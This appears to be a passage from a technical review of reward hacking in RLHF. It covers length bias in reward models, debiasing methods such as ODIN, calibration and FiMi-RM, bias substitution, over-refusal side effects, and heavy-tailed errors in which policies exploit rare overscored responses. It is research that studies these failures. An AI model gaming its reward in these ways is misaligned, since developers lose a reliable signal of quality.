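Best-of-n sampling gives nearly the same results in the toy model. At n = 134, which corresponds to 3.9 nats, it raises the proxy reward by about 2.6 standard deviations, compared with 2.8 for the optimal policy. Length still accounts for 80 percent of the gain. True quality rises by about 0.86, slightly more than under the optimal policy, because choosing the top-scoring response also makes lengths less variable.

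The toy model has a single peak because expected true quality rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a more general theorem: for any bounded true reward, under best-of-n and similar methods, average true reward either moves in one direction or reverses direction exactly once as optimization increases. This is too broad, because if true reward rises, dips and rises again as the proxy reward increases, its average can reverse direction twice.

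### Taking length out of the reward

Now suppose a developer removes the length term, so that the proxy reward is just q. The policy no longer lengthens its responses, and true quality rises by 0.0625/β at a KL divergence of 0.03125/β². In terms of d,

change in true quality = 0.354d.

This improvement in content equals σ√(2·KL) with σ = 0.25, the limit that Aouad and colleagues prove for normally distributed rewards, so no policy can improve content more at the same KL divergence. There is also no overoptimization, because the reward measures only real quality.

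The next table compares this debiased reward with the biased one and with a perfect reward, equal to true quality itself.

| KL divergence (nats) | Biased reward | Debiased reward | Perfect reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.50 | +0.28 | +0.55 |
| 2.5 | +0.75 | +0.56 | +0.95 |
| 3.9 | +0.78 | +0.70 | +1.12 |
| 4.8 | +0.77 | +0.77 | +1.21 |
| 10.0 | +0.50 | +1.12 | +1.60 |
| 15.6 | 0.00 | +1.40 | +1.90 |

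The biased reward does better than the debiased one below about 4.8 nats of KL and worse above that. Its early advantage comes from extra length, which is useful at first and easy to obtain because the reference policy's responses already vary a lot in length. Even a reward of 0.01x, which ignores content, would raise true quality by 0.40 at 0.6 nats, more than the debiased reward does. This may partly explain why Singhal and colleagues' length-only policies did so well.

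Whether debiasing helps therefore depends on how far the developer intends to optimize. Removing length from the reward lowers quality for a developer who stops at 2 nats, but more than doubles the gain for one who goes to 10 nats.

Comparing the two rewards at the same β would be misleading. At β = 0.2, the debiased policy moves only 0.8 nats and gains 0.31, while the biased policy gains 0.78. Most of that difference arises because removing the length term shrinks the reward, which makes the same penalty relatively stronger. The developer would have to lower β to about 0.09 to let the debiased policy move 3.9 nats.

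Neither reward comes close to the perfect one. Under the perfect reward, the average response grows by 100/(1 + 4β) tokens, so it approaches the ideal length but never passes it. A simpler compromise is to keep some credit for length. With 0.003 points per token instead of 0.01, true quality rises by 1.06 at 3.9 nats, close to the perfect reward's 1.12. The best amount of credit falls as the KL budget grows, and finding it requires some measure of true quality.

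### If content and length are related

Real responses with better content are often longer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula that covers this case. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the formula applies to any bounded feature g of a response:

change in average g = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z,

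where the covariance is taken over the reference policy's responses and Z is the average of exp(r/β). Under a strong penalty this reduces to the approximation that Choi and colleagues use, Cov(g, r)/β. In the toy model the approximation is exact for average content and average length at every β.

If content and length have a correlation of 0.5, average content rises by 0.125/β, twice as much as before, because selecting longer responses also selects better ones. Length supplies 71 percent of the proxy gain instead of 80 percent, and this share is still the same at every β.

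The correlation also distorts Singhal and colleagues' measure. Comparing responses of equal length would put the share of the gain not due to length at 11 percent, although better content supplies 29 percent.

With this correlation, deleting the length term no longer stops responses from growing. At 3.9 nats, a policy trained on q alone would write about 70 extra tokens per response, since better content tends to be longer. This may be why RLCD's balanced reward model still lengthened answers. Debiasing also becomes worthwhile at a lower KL divergence, about 2 nats instead of 4.8.

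If the correlation is −0.5, so that longer responses tend to be worse, optimizing the biased reward doesn't improve content, because the gain from selecting on q exactly cancels the loss from selecting longer responses.

### If the distributions are not normal

The mix stays constant because reweighting a normal distribution by exp(r/β) moves its mean without changing its variance. With other distributions, the share due to length can change with β.

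Suppose, for example, that no response can exceed the original average by more than 50 tokens, and lengths otherwise follow the same bell curve. As β falls, more responses come close to the limit, and further reward has to come from content. The content share of the proxy gain rises from 34 percent at β = 0.5 to 54 percent at β = 0.1. This fits the high non-length share on Stack, where answers were close to the limit. With such a limit, a stronger penalty would also lower the content share, as happened on RLCD, although most answers there were well short of the limit.

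The assumption that reward rises linearly with length may also be wrong. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that an ordinary reward model's scores flatten beyond roughly 100 tokens. A reward that flattens limits padding by itself, much as the perfect reward does.

A reward that grows faster than linearly with length is more dangerous. Suppose the proxy reward is q + 0.01x + 0.00005x², so each extra token adds more reward than the one before. The average response then grows by 100/(4β − 1) tokens. At β = 0.5 that is 100 tokens, twice the growth under the linear reward. At β = 0.3 it is 500 tokens, compared with 83 under the linear reward. At β = 0.25 and below, the penalized objective has no maximum because the reward for extra length grows faster than the penalty. Only a limit on response length would then stop the growth.

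*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that a limit proportional to √KL holds when the reward has sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme scores are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. The limit can fail when errors have heavier tails.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a bad trait may spread under a weak penalty even if responses with the trait have a lower average reward than responses without it, as long as a few of them score extremely high. A small test at a high β could therefore show the trait declining when training at a low β would increase it.

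### If training misses the optimum or the reward changes

The calculations assume that training finds the optimal policy, but PPO uses KL less efficiently. If half of a policy's KL came from changes that didn't affect its reward, the peak in the toy model would still be +0.78 but would occur at 7.8 nats. For the same reason, the 4.8-nat crossover can't be used to predict when debiasing becomes worthwhile under PPO.

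Imperfect training can also change the mix of padding and better content. A policy may learn to write longer responses before it learns to write better ones, in which case early training would add more padding than the toy model predicts. None of these experiments tests this directly.

Finally, the toy model keeps the proxy reward fixed throughout training. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares a fixed reward with one refitted as the policy changes. The reward came from a discriminator trained to distinguish the policy's responses from human demonstrations, with length as one of its inputs. With a frozen discriminator, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The frozen discriminators also had positive coefficients on both length and squared length, like the accelerating reward above. With refitting, the average grew only from 553 to 648 tokens, even though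 length remained an input. Once the policy writes more than people do, extra length helps identify its responses, so refitting can remove the reward for padding. The paper claims only that refitting prevented this failure in these runs, not that it prevents reward hacking in general.

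## Removing length from the reward model, and the biases that take its place

The preference for length in a trained reward model is mixed in with everything else the model has learned, so developers have to identify it before they can remove it. They can't just delete a term from a formula, as they could in a toy model. Several methods now bring the measured correlation between length and score close to zero. Whether these methods lead to better policies is less clear, because a policy that can no longer gain reward from length may exploit another bias.

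### Two scores from one model

*ODIN* introduced a method that separates length from quality during reward model training. An ordinary reward model ends in one layer, or head, that turns its internal representation of a response into a score. ODIN's reward model has two heads, which produce a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L, and its training combines three losses.

The first is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores:

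−log σ( r_Q(y_w) + r_L(y_w) − r_Q(y_l) − r_L(y_l) ).

This loss doesn't determine which head learns what. The second loss does:

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. It pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward 0 and the length score's toward 1. The third loss is the absolute value of the dot product of the two heads' weights. It pushes the heads to use perpendicular directions in the model's internal representation. The model could satisfy the last two losses cheaply by setting the quality head's weights to zero, so ODIN normalizes the weights to rule this out.

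The length head can fit the part of the labels that length predicts. If annotators chose an answer mainly because it was longer, a model with one head can fit that label only by scoring long answers higher. With two heads, the length score can account for the choice, so the quality head can learn from other features. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy with r_Q alone.

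The experiments used Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Kendall's rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 with an ordinary reward model to 0.01 with ODIN. Accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent.

However, the reward model's choices still depended on length despite the near-zero correlation. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 66 percent of the test comparisons. Combining that figure with the accuracies in the next table gives the share of comparisons in which each reward model chose the longer answer.

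| Reward model | Accuracy when annotators preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when they preferred the shorter | Chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| ODIN without the third loss | 83.3% | 44.8% | 74% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |

ODIN still chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did, likely because its second loss computes one correlation across the preferred answers in a batch and another across the rejected ones. Neither correlation compares two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters when a policy learns what to write.

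### Comparing policies at the same length

*ODIN* uses GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers to 300 prompts with Vicuna's. The win score is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so 50 means parity with Vicuna. To keep GPT-4's own length bias out of the results, the paper plots each policy's score against the average length of its answers and compares the best scores that different methods reach at each length.

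Before testing ODIN, the researchers tried to limit length bias by tuning PPO with an ordinary reward model. They varied the KL coefficient β from 0.0025 to 0.02, along with the learning rate, PPO's clipping range ε and the amount of older data in each update. A larger β prevented excessive growth in length, but the policy stayed closer to Vicuna and the policy's win score fell. This matches what Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT when they tripled β.

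The KL coefficient β mattered much less once the researchers clipped the reward, replacing any score above a limit c with c and any score below −c with −c. Changing β then had only a marginal effect on the best scores at lengths near Vicuna's. A plausible explanation is that both methods discourage chasing extreme scores, the KL penalty by penalizing it and clipping by removing the extra reward. But a limit that is too low also hides real differences between good answers. With c = 1, clipping hindered learning under ReMax, a simpler algorithm that the researchers tested alongside PPO.

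The other settings followed no simple rule either. A smaller ε improved the best scores by about 2.5 points without reward clipping, but its effect was irregular with clipping. Training on more of the older data led to longer answers, although the researchers had expected it to reduce reward hacking.

They also tried a length penalty, which subtracts a constant times the number of tokens from the reward. It improved scores at a given length, but less than ODIN did. One reason they give is that a penalty proportional to length can remove only a linear relationship between length and reward.

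With both PPO and ReMax, policies trained with ODIN had higher win scores than the best baselines at every average answer length above 210 tokens. Vicuna's answers averaged 220 tokens. The baselines were strong because they included runs with clipping and length penalties and used a larger search over settings. In a human study, eight students compared policies whose answers were similar in length and preferred those trained with ODIN to those trained with a length penalty.

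Later tests of ODIN were less favorable. Bu and colleagues found no advantage over an ordinary reward model on WebGPT, though they compared policies after the same number of training steps, not at the same length. Lamparth and colleagues cite another test, by Kim and colleagues (2026), in which a policy trained with ODIN had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.0 percent for one trained with an ordinary reward model. The ODIN policy also did worse than the model it started from, which scored 17.0 percent, so the implementation may have failed.

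### Subtracting a curve from finished scores

ODIN requires a new reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of an existing one. They assume that each score is the sum of a calibrated score and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(length of y).

The method estimates b by fitting a smooth curve of score against length to a large set of scored responses. At each length, it fits a straight line to nearby responses, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and takes the line's value at that length. It then repeats the fit with less weight on responses far from the curve, so that a few odd scores don't distort it. The calibrated score is the original score minus the height of the curve at that response's length.

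For example, suppose responses of about 100 words score 1.0 on average and responses of about 300 words score 1.8. Before calibration, a 300-word answer with a score of 2.0 beats a 100-word answer with a score of 1.5. After calibration, the long answer scores 0.2 and the short one scores 0.5, so the short answer wins because it exceeds the average for its length by more.

The method needs no new labels or training, and calibrating 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. Huang and colleagues tested it on 33 reward models using the original RewardBench. Average performance rose by 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 for a fixed length penalty. The effect on individual models ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 9.2, and strongly biased models gained the most. Calibration also brought rankings of 184 language models closer to those from GPT-4 and from people.

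Lamparth and colleagues also relabeled preference data with the calibrated scores and trained policies on it. They report that this raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for policies based on Llama 3 and about 7 points for policies based on Gemma 2, compared with using the original scores.

The curve captures any relationship between length and score, including one that reflects real quality. Huang and colleagues treat the whole relationship as bias because they assume that true quality doesn't depend on length on average. AlpacaEval's correction also compares answers as if they were equally long, so a high length-controlled win rate is weak evidence for that assumption.

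### Learning the curve during training

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* combines the two approaches. Its method, FiMi-RM, starts by training an ordinary reward model and letting it become biased. A small second network then learns to predict the reward model's score from the length of each response alone, which produces a curve of score against length.

In the final stage, the two models train in turns, switching every eight steps. The reward model trains on the usual ranking loss plus the absolute correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions, so it learns to give scores that are hard to predict from length. The small network then learns whatever relationship with length remains. It can learn that scores rise and then fall as answers get longer, even when the correlation between score and length is zero.

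In the fitted curve, score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token would therefore correct too little for short answers or too much for long ones.

The main experiments used reward models trained on 30,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless conversations. The next table gives the results for models based on Qwen2.5-7B. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, with best-of-8 sampling and the supervised model as the opponent.

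| Reward model | Accuracy when annotators preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when they preferred the shorter | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |

Annotators preferred the longer answer in 58 percent of these comparisons. By the same calculation as before, the ordinary reward model scored the longer answer higher about 65 percent of the time, ODIN 63 percent and FiMi-RM 57 percent. Overall accuracy was nearly the same for FiMi-RM (69.8 percent) and the ordinary model (70.1 percent).

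The gap of about one point between FiMi-RM and ODIN could be due to chance, since the test used only 805 prompts and the paper reports no uncertainty. The improvement over the ordinary reward model is more convincing. FiMi-RM's raw win rate also rose, from 73.8 to 76.4 percent, even though its answers were shorter and a judge biased toward length would have favored the longer ones. With models based on Gemma2-9B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 62.9 to 66.7 percent.

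### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

All three methods correct only for length. Lamparth and colleagues object that removing one feature from the reward does not remove the pressure to exploit the reward model. If the reward model's scores also depend on confidence, flattery or formatting, correcting for length can push the policy toward those instead, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

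Their main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the starting policy and Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the recent reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. They trained the policy with GRPO for 600 steps, with β fixed at 0.02, on the reward

r(x, y) − λ·(number of tokens)/100.

They set λ to 0, 4 and 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the policies on the benchmarks MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and TriviaQA, which has factual questions without answer choices. On TriviaQA, the policy also had to state the probability that its answer was correct.

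| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, and MMLU accuracy did not change. But with λ = 8, the policy got many more TriviaQA questions wrong while its stated confidence rose slightly. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.25 to 0.41. Stated confidence also became less predictive of which answers were correct. None of this happened without the penalty, so training with the reward model alone was not the cause.

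Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging. Earlier research found that models write more when they are unsure and that reward models score confident answers higher. An answer without its qualifications is shorter and sounds more certain, so both parts of the reward favor it.

This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the loss of accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points at λ = 0 and by 43 points at λ = 8. Of the 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Dropping a hedge doesn't make a correct answer wrong, so something else must have lowered accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change.

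The size of the drop is also uncertain. The 95 percent interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is 29 to 52 percent because the four runs differed a lot. At λ = 4 the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar earlier result from Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained three language models with PPO and a length penalty. GPT-4's preference for the policies still declined late in training. The remaining problem was excessive refusal, which Miao and colleagues illustrated with examples but did not measure against a policy trained without the penalty.

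### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

Developers usually check a debiased reward model on a fixed set of responses. This can confirm that the score no longer depends on length in those responses, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that it can't show whether a policy trained with the corrected reward will be better.

A simplified version of their proof describes a response by its length, confidence and quality, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The true reward is quality alone, while the proxy reward is the sum of all three. The features are uncorrelated in the test set, and in a regression on that set each unit of length adds one point of reward. The correction therefore subtracts length, which leaves confidence plus quality. Every later test on the same data will show no effect of length on the corrected reward.

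The effect on the policy depends on different data, namely the reference policy's responses. As in the toy model, optimization shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the reward over these responses, divided by β. Subtracting length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −Cov(length, confidence)/β and average quality by −Cov(length, quality)/β. With β = 1, four reference policies give four different outcomes.

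| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction, the test set and the definition of true quality are the same in every row, so no score computed from the test set can distinguish the four cases, even if it uses the true quality of each response. Adding more features to the test doesn't help, because it still wouldn't show how those features occur together in the reference policy's responses.

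Every change in the table is inversely proportional to the KL coefficient, so a stronger penalty shrinks both benefits and harms but can't turn one into the other.

In the original proof, length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls in the second and third cases. Lamparth and colleagues still call the third case substitution because their definition counts any increase or decrease in another spurious feature. This definition is broader than the idea of one bias replacing another.

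The four outcomes differ in whether average quality improved and whether some other unwanted feature changed. A developer can tell them apart by training one policy with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, then comparing their responses. This requires a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of unwanted features to check, and the test would miss a policy that exploits a feature not on the list.

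A developer can also estimate the outcome without training anything if the test responses come from the reference policy. Weighting those responses by exp(r/β) approximates the optimal policy. The estimate becomes unreliable when β is small, because the optimized policy then depends on responses that rarely appear in the sample.

The theorem shows that fixed tests can fail, but they can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting policies was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. With a moderate KL penalty, the correlation for PPO rose to 0.67. This increase fits the theory, since a policy that stays closer to the reference policy produces responses more like ordinary ones.

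### No bias on average, but bias within each prompt

Lamparth and colleagues also used best-of-64 sampling to test two published corrections. The first was Huang and colleagues' calibration method. The second, from Fein and colleagues, finds the direction in which the reward model's internal representations of long and short responses to the same prompt differ, then removes that direction.

On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average strength of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

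| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate after calibration | Win rate after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
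| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The win rates are length-controlled and compare the responses that each corrected reward model selected with those that the original selected.

After calibration, all four newer models favored shorter answers within a prompt, and in three of them the correlation between length and reward was stronger than before. On grade-school math problems, all four instead favored longer answers, and did so more strongly than the original models had favored either longer or shorter ones.

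Differences between prompts can distort any pooled correlation, and they probably explain both results. If prompts that call for longer answers also receive higher scores, the pooled curve slopes upward, and subtracting it penalizes length within each prompt. In math, harder problems may need longer solutions and receive lower scores, so the curve would slope downward and subtracting it would reward length. Fein and colleagues' method avoids this problem by comparing responses to the same prompt.

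The effects on quality were small. With calibration, the win rate fell to less than two points below parity for two reward models and rose slightly for two others. The largest loss was in math, where the accuracy of the answers that AllenAI-Llama-8B selected fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent. The within-prompt correlation did not reliably predict quality. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the strongest preference for short answers, yet its win rate improved. Lamparth and colleagues left the strength of the correction at its default for every model, although Huang and colleagues allow users to adjust it.

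This experiment shows that a correction can succeed on pooled data but fail where selection takes place. The researchers didn't measure whether confidence or any other feature changed, so the experiment isn't evidence that another bias replaced length.

### The case for debiasing

Lamparth and colleagues' broadest claim is that none of the 30 published works they surveyed on reducing biases in preference learning provided enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' own best-of-n tests. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out that another bias had replaced the original. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on policy quality.

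That standard is strict because a method has to improve quality and leave every other spurious feature on a stated list unchanged. A developer might reasonably accept a correction that makes answers much better but slightly more confident. Failing to meet the standard is also weak evidence of how often substitution occurs, since hardly anyone had looked for it.

The GRPO experiment may also be a poor test of debiasing methods such as ODIN, calibration and FiMi-RM, which try to make the reward independent of length so that a policy gains nothing by writing less. The GRPO runs instead rewarded the policy for every token it removed, at a rate that Lamparth and colleagues chose without estimating how much the reward model favored length. Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the average answer, so there was little length bias to correct. The weaker penalty brought answers back to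 about their original length without clear harm. The stronger penalty did clear harm, but it also made answers shorter than the starting model's, so the harm may be better described as overcorrection.

Lamparth and colleagues propose checking for this by applying only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction improves quality, the full correction was too strong, and if none does, the correction removed something useful. They did not run this check on their best-of-n results. They also compared the GRPO policies after the same number of steps, not at the same KL divergence, so some of the accuracy could have been lost because the penalized policies moved further from the reference.

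The best evidence for debiasing is that several corrected reward models produced better policies. Fein and colleagues' method improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models, even in a test designed to expose failures. (Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers.) Policies trained on FiMi-RM's labels also did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model's labels. The tests were MT-Bench, which covers multi-turn conversation, and IFEval, which checks whether responses follow precise instructions. Policies trained with ODIN kept their scores on MMLU and improved slightly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Both of those tests were multiple choice, however, and the GRPO experiment suggests that multiple-choice accuracy can hold steady while free-form answers get worse.

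One way to keep other biases from replacing length bias is to correct several at once. Lamparth and colleagues' survey includes two attempts from 2026 with contrasting results. In one, Srivastava and colleagues trained a reward model called CROME on altered responses that taught it to respond to real differences in quality and ignore irrelevant ones. The policy trained with CROME had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9 percent, compared with 52.4 percent for one trained with an ordinary reward model, and its answers were slightly shorter. Refusals of harmless requests, a possible side effect of the kind researchers rarely measure, rose by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points in a separate best-of-n test.

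Wang and colleagues instead reweighted individual comparisons in the training data according to their estimated effect on a benchmark of style biases. Accuracy fell by 44 percentage points on the part of the benchmark that covers responses to safe requests. They traced the loss to comparisons in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Reducing the weight of those comparisons weakened the preference for length but also taught the reward model to favor needless refusals. They did not train a policy, so it is unknown how much of this bias a policy would have learned.

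Correcting one bias can help or hinder the correction of another, depending on how the two are related, and the evidence on length and sycophancy is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues (2026), in which a policy trained to exploit either bias became worse on both, which suggests that the two could also decline together. But in 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that responses endorsing the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so pressure to be brief could encourage sycophancy. It did not measurably increase sycophancy in their GRPO runs, although the starting model already abandoned many correct answers when a user questioned them, which left less room for an increase.

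## Heavy-tailed reward errors and the chi-squared alternative to KL

A corrected reward model still has undiscovered errors, and developers rely on the KL penalty to limit how far the policy can exploit them. This works only if the responses with the largest errors are rare enough under the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when they are not, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while their KL divergence approaches zero and their true quality stays the same.

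### Light and heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. Over the reference policy's responses, X has some distribution, and its upper tail is the probability P(X > t) that the error exceeds a high value t. The tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential, which means that

e^(at)·P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every a > 0.

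Otherwise it is light. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while wealth and financial returns have heavy ones.

The difference determines how much KL divergence it takes to raise the average error. Suppose a policy copies the reference policy, except that it gives responses with errors above t a total probability of 1/t. Since (1/t)·t = 1, the average error rises by about one point or more. If those responses have total probability q under the reference policy, the KL divergence is roughly (1/t)·log(1/q).

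| Chance of an error above t | KL at t = 100 | KL at t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−t²/2), as in a normal distribution | 50 nats | 5,000 nats |
| exp(−t) | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| exp(−√t) | 0.044 | 0.009 |
| 1/t³ | 0.082 | 0.002 |

When the tails are light (top two rows), using rarer and larger errors never reduces the KL divergence needed to gain the extra point, but when they are heavy (bottom two rows), the required KL divergence falls toward zero. Kwa and colleagues prove their result with the same construction, in which the policy gains c points by giving those responses a probability of c/t.

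### What the theorems say about quality

The favorable theorem assumes that true quality V and error X are independent, that both have light tails, and that quality has no upper limit. Average true quality under the optimal penalized policy then rises without limit as β approaches zero. The weight exp(r/β) splits into exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), so with V and X independent, the policy reweights quality exactly as it would if the reward had no error. The error adds to the KL divergence but doesn't lower quality.

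Strictly, this requires tails lighter than exponential. If the error tail is exp(−t), the average of exp(X/β) is infinite for β ≤ 1, so no optimal policy exists.

The unfavorable theorem doesn't require independence. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite average under the reference policy, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. If true quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference can't have much higher quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, because quality ends up no higher than it would be without optimization.

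The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both grow, in which case quality might still improve. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. They argue that once proxy reward is large, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and stay within the target by giving up quality elsewhere.

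### A rare response with a huge score

Suppose the reference policy gives some type of response with probability 10⁻¹², and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000,000. A new policy gives it with probability 0.001 and otherwise copies the reference policy. The KL divergence is

0.001·log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999·log(0.999) = 0.021 − 0.001 = 0.02 nats.

Average proxy reward rises by 1,000, while the KL penalty at β = 0.1 deducts 0.002 points. Only 0.1 percent of the output has changed, so a win rate could change by at most 0.1 percentage points. A low KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that a policy isn't exploiting its reward model.

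At β = 0.1, the optimal penalized policy gives the million-point response virtually every time, because the KL divergence is then only log 10¹², or 27.6 nats, and the penalty is 2.8 points. The coefficient β would have to exceed about 36,000 to keep the response's probability below one half.

A heavy tail always has a rarer response with an error large enough to outweigh the KL penalty, so a single response like this doesn't make a tail heavy.

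PPO is also unlikely to discover the response, since it learns only from responses it samples, and a run of a million samples would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including it. Training can reach such a response only if smaller steps toward it also raise the reward. Kwa and colleagues built a reward with that property and used it to train a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They treated a reward model's score as true quality and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. During training, they adjusted the KL coefficient to keep the divergence near 0.5. Midway through, the policy wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later its responses consisted almost entirely of "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

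A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post about the result, objected that developers would notice such responses during training because their rewards would be outliers. This is a strong objection for current methods, since one response in a thousand in the example above would have a reward of a million. The person who replied agreed, but said that future training methods might be harder for developers to inspect.

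The results of best-of-n sampling also depend on the tails of the error distribution. Kwa and colleagues drew quality and error independently from artificial distributions and kept the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 samples. With normal errors, the quality of the chosen sample kept rising as the number of samples grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then fell, with the decline in most cases starting between 100 and 1,000 samples. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, it never rose much above zero.

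### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of at most 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, a setup closer to training.

They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how slowly a tail falls. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution. One outlier could indicate a heavy tail, but the scores were also consistent with a light one.

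Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method developed to break models' safety training. The best sequence scored only 2.24 and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, even though its KL divergence would reach 13.35 nats.

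These results support the view that the KL penalty was of some use for reward models of this kind. They are weaker evidence about the rarest errors, because a sample of 16,000 reveals little about responses rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The tests also measured the tail of the reward instead of the tail of the error. A light-tailed reward usually means a light-tailed error, though heavy tails in the error and the true reward could cancel out. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards.

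Rare errors can do damage even when they are modest. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified case in which the reference policy gives bad responses with a small probability and a judge overrates them. Suppose that probability is 0.001, and the judge scores bad responses one point above good ones when they should score one point below. The judge's mean squared error on samples from the reference policy is only 0.004, but the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives bad responses 96 percent of the time.

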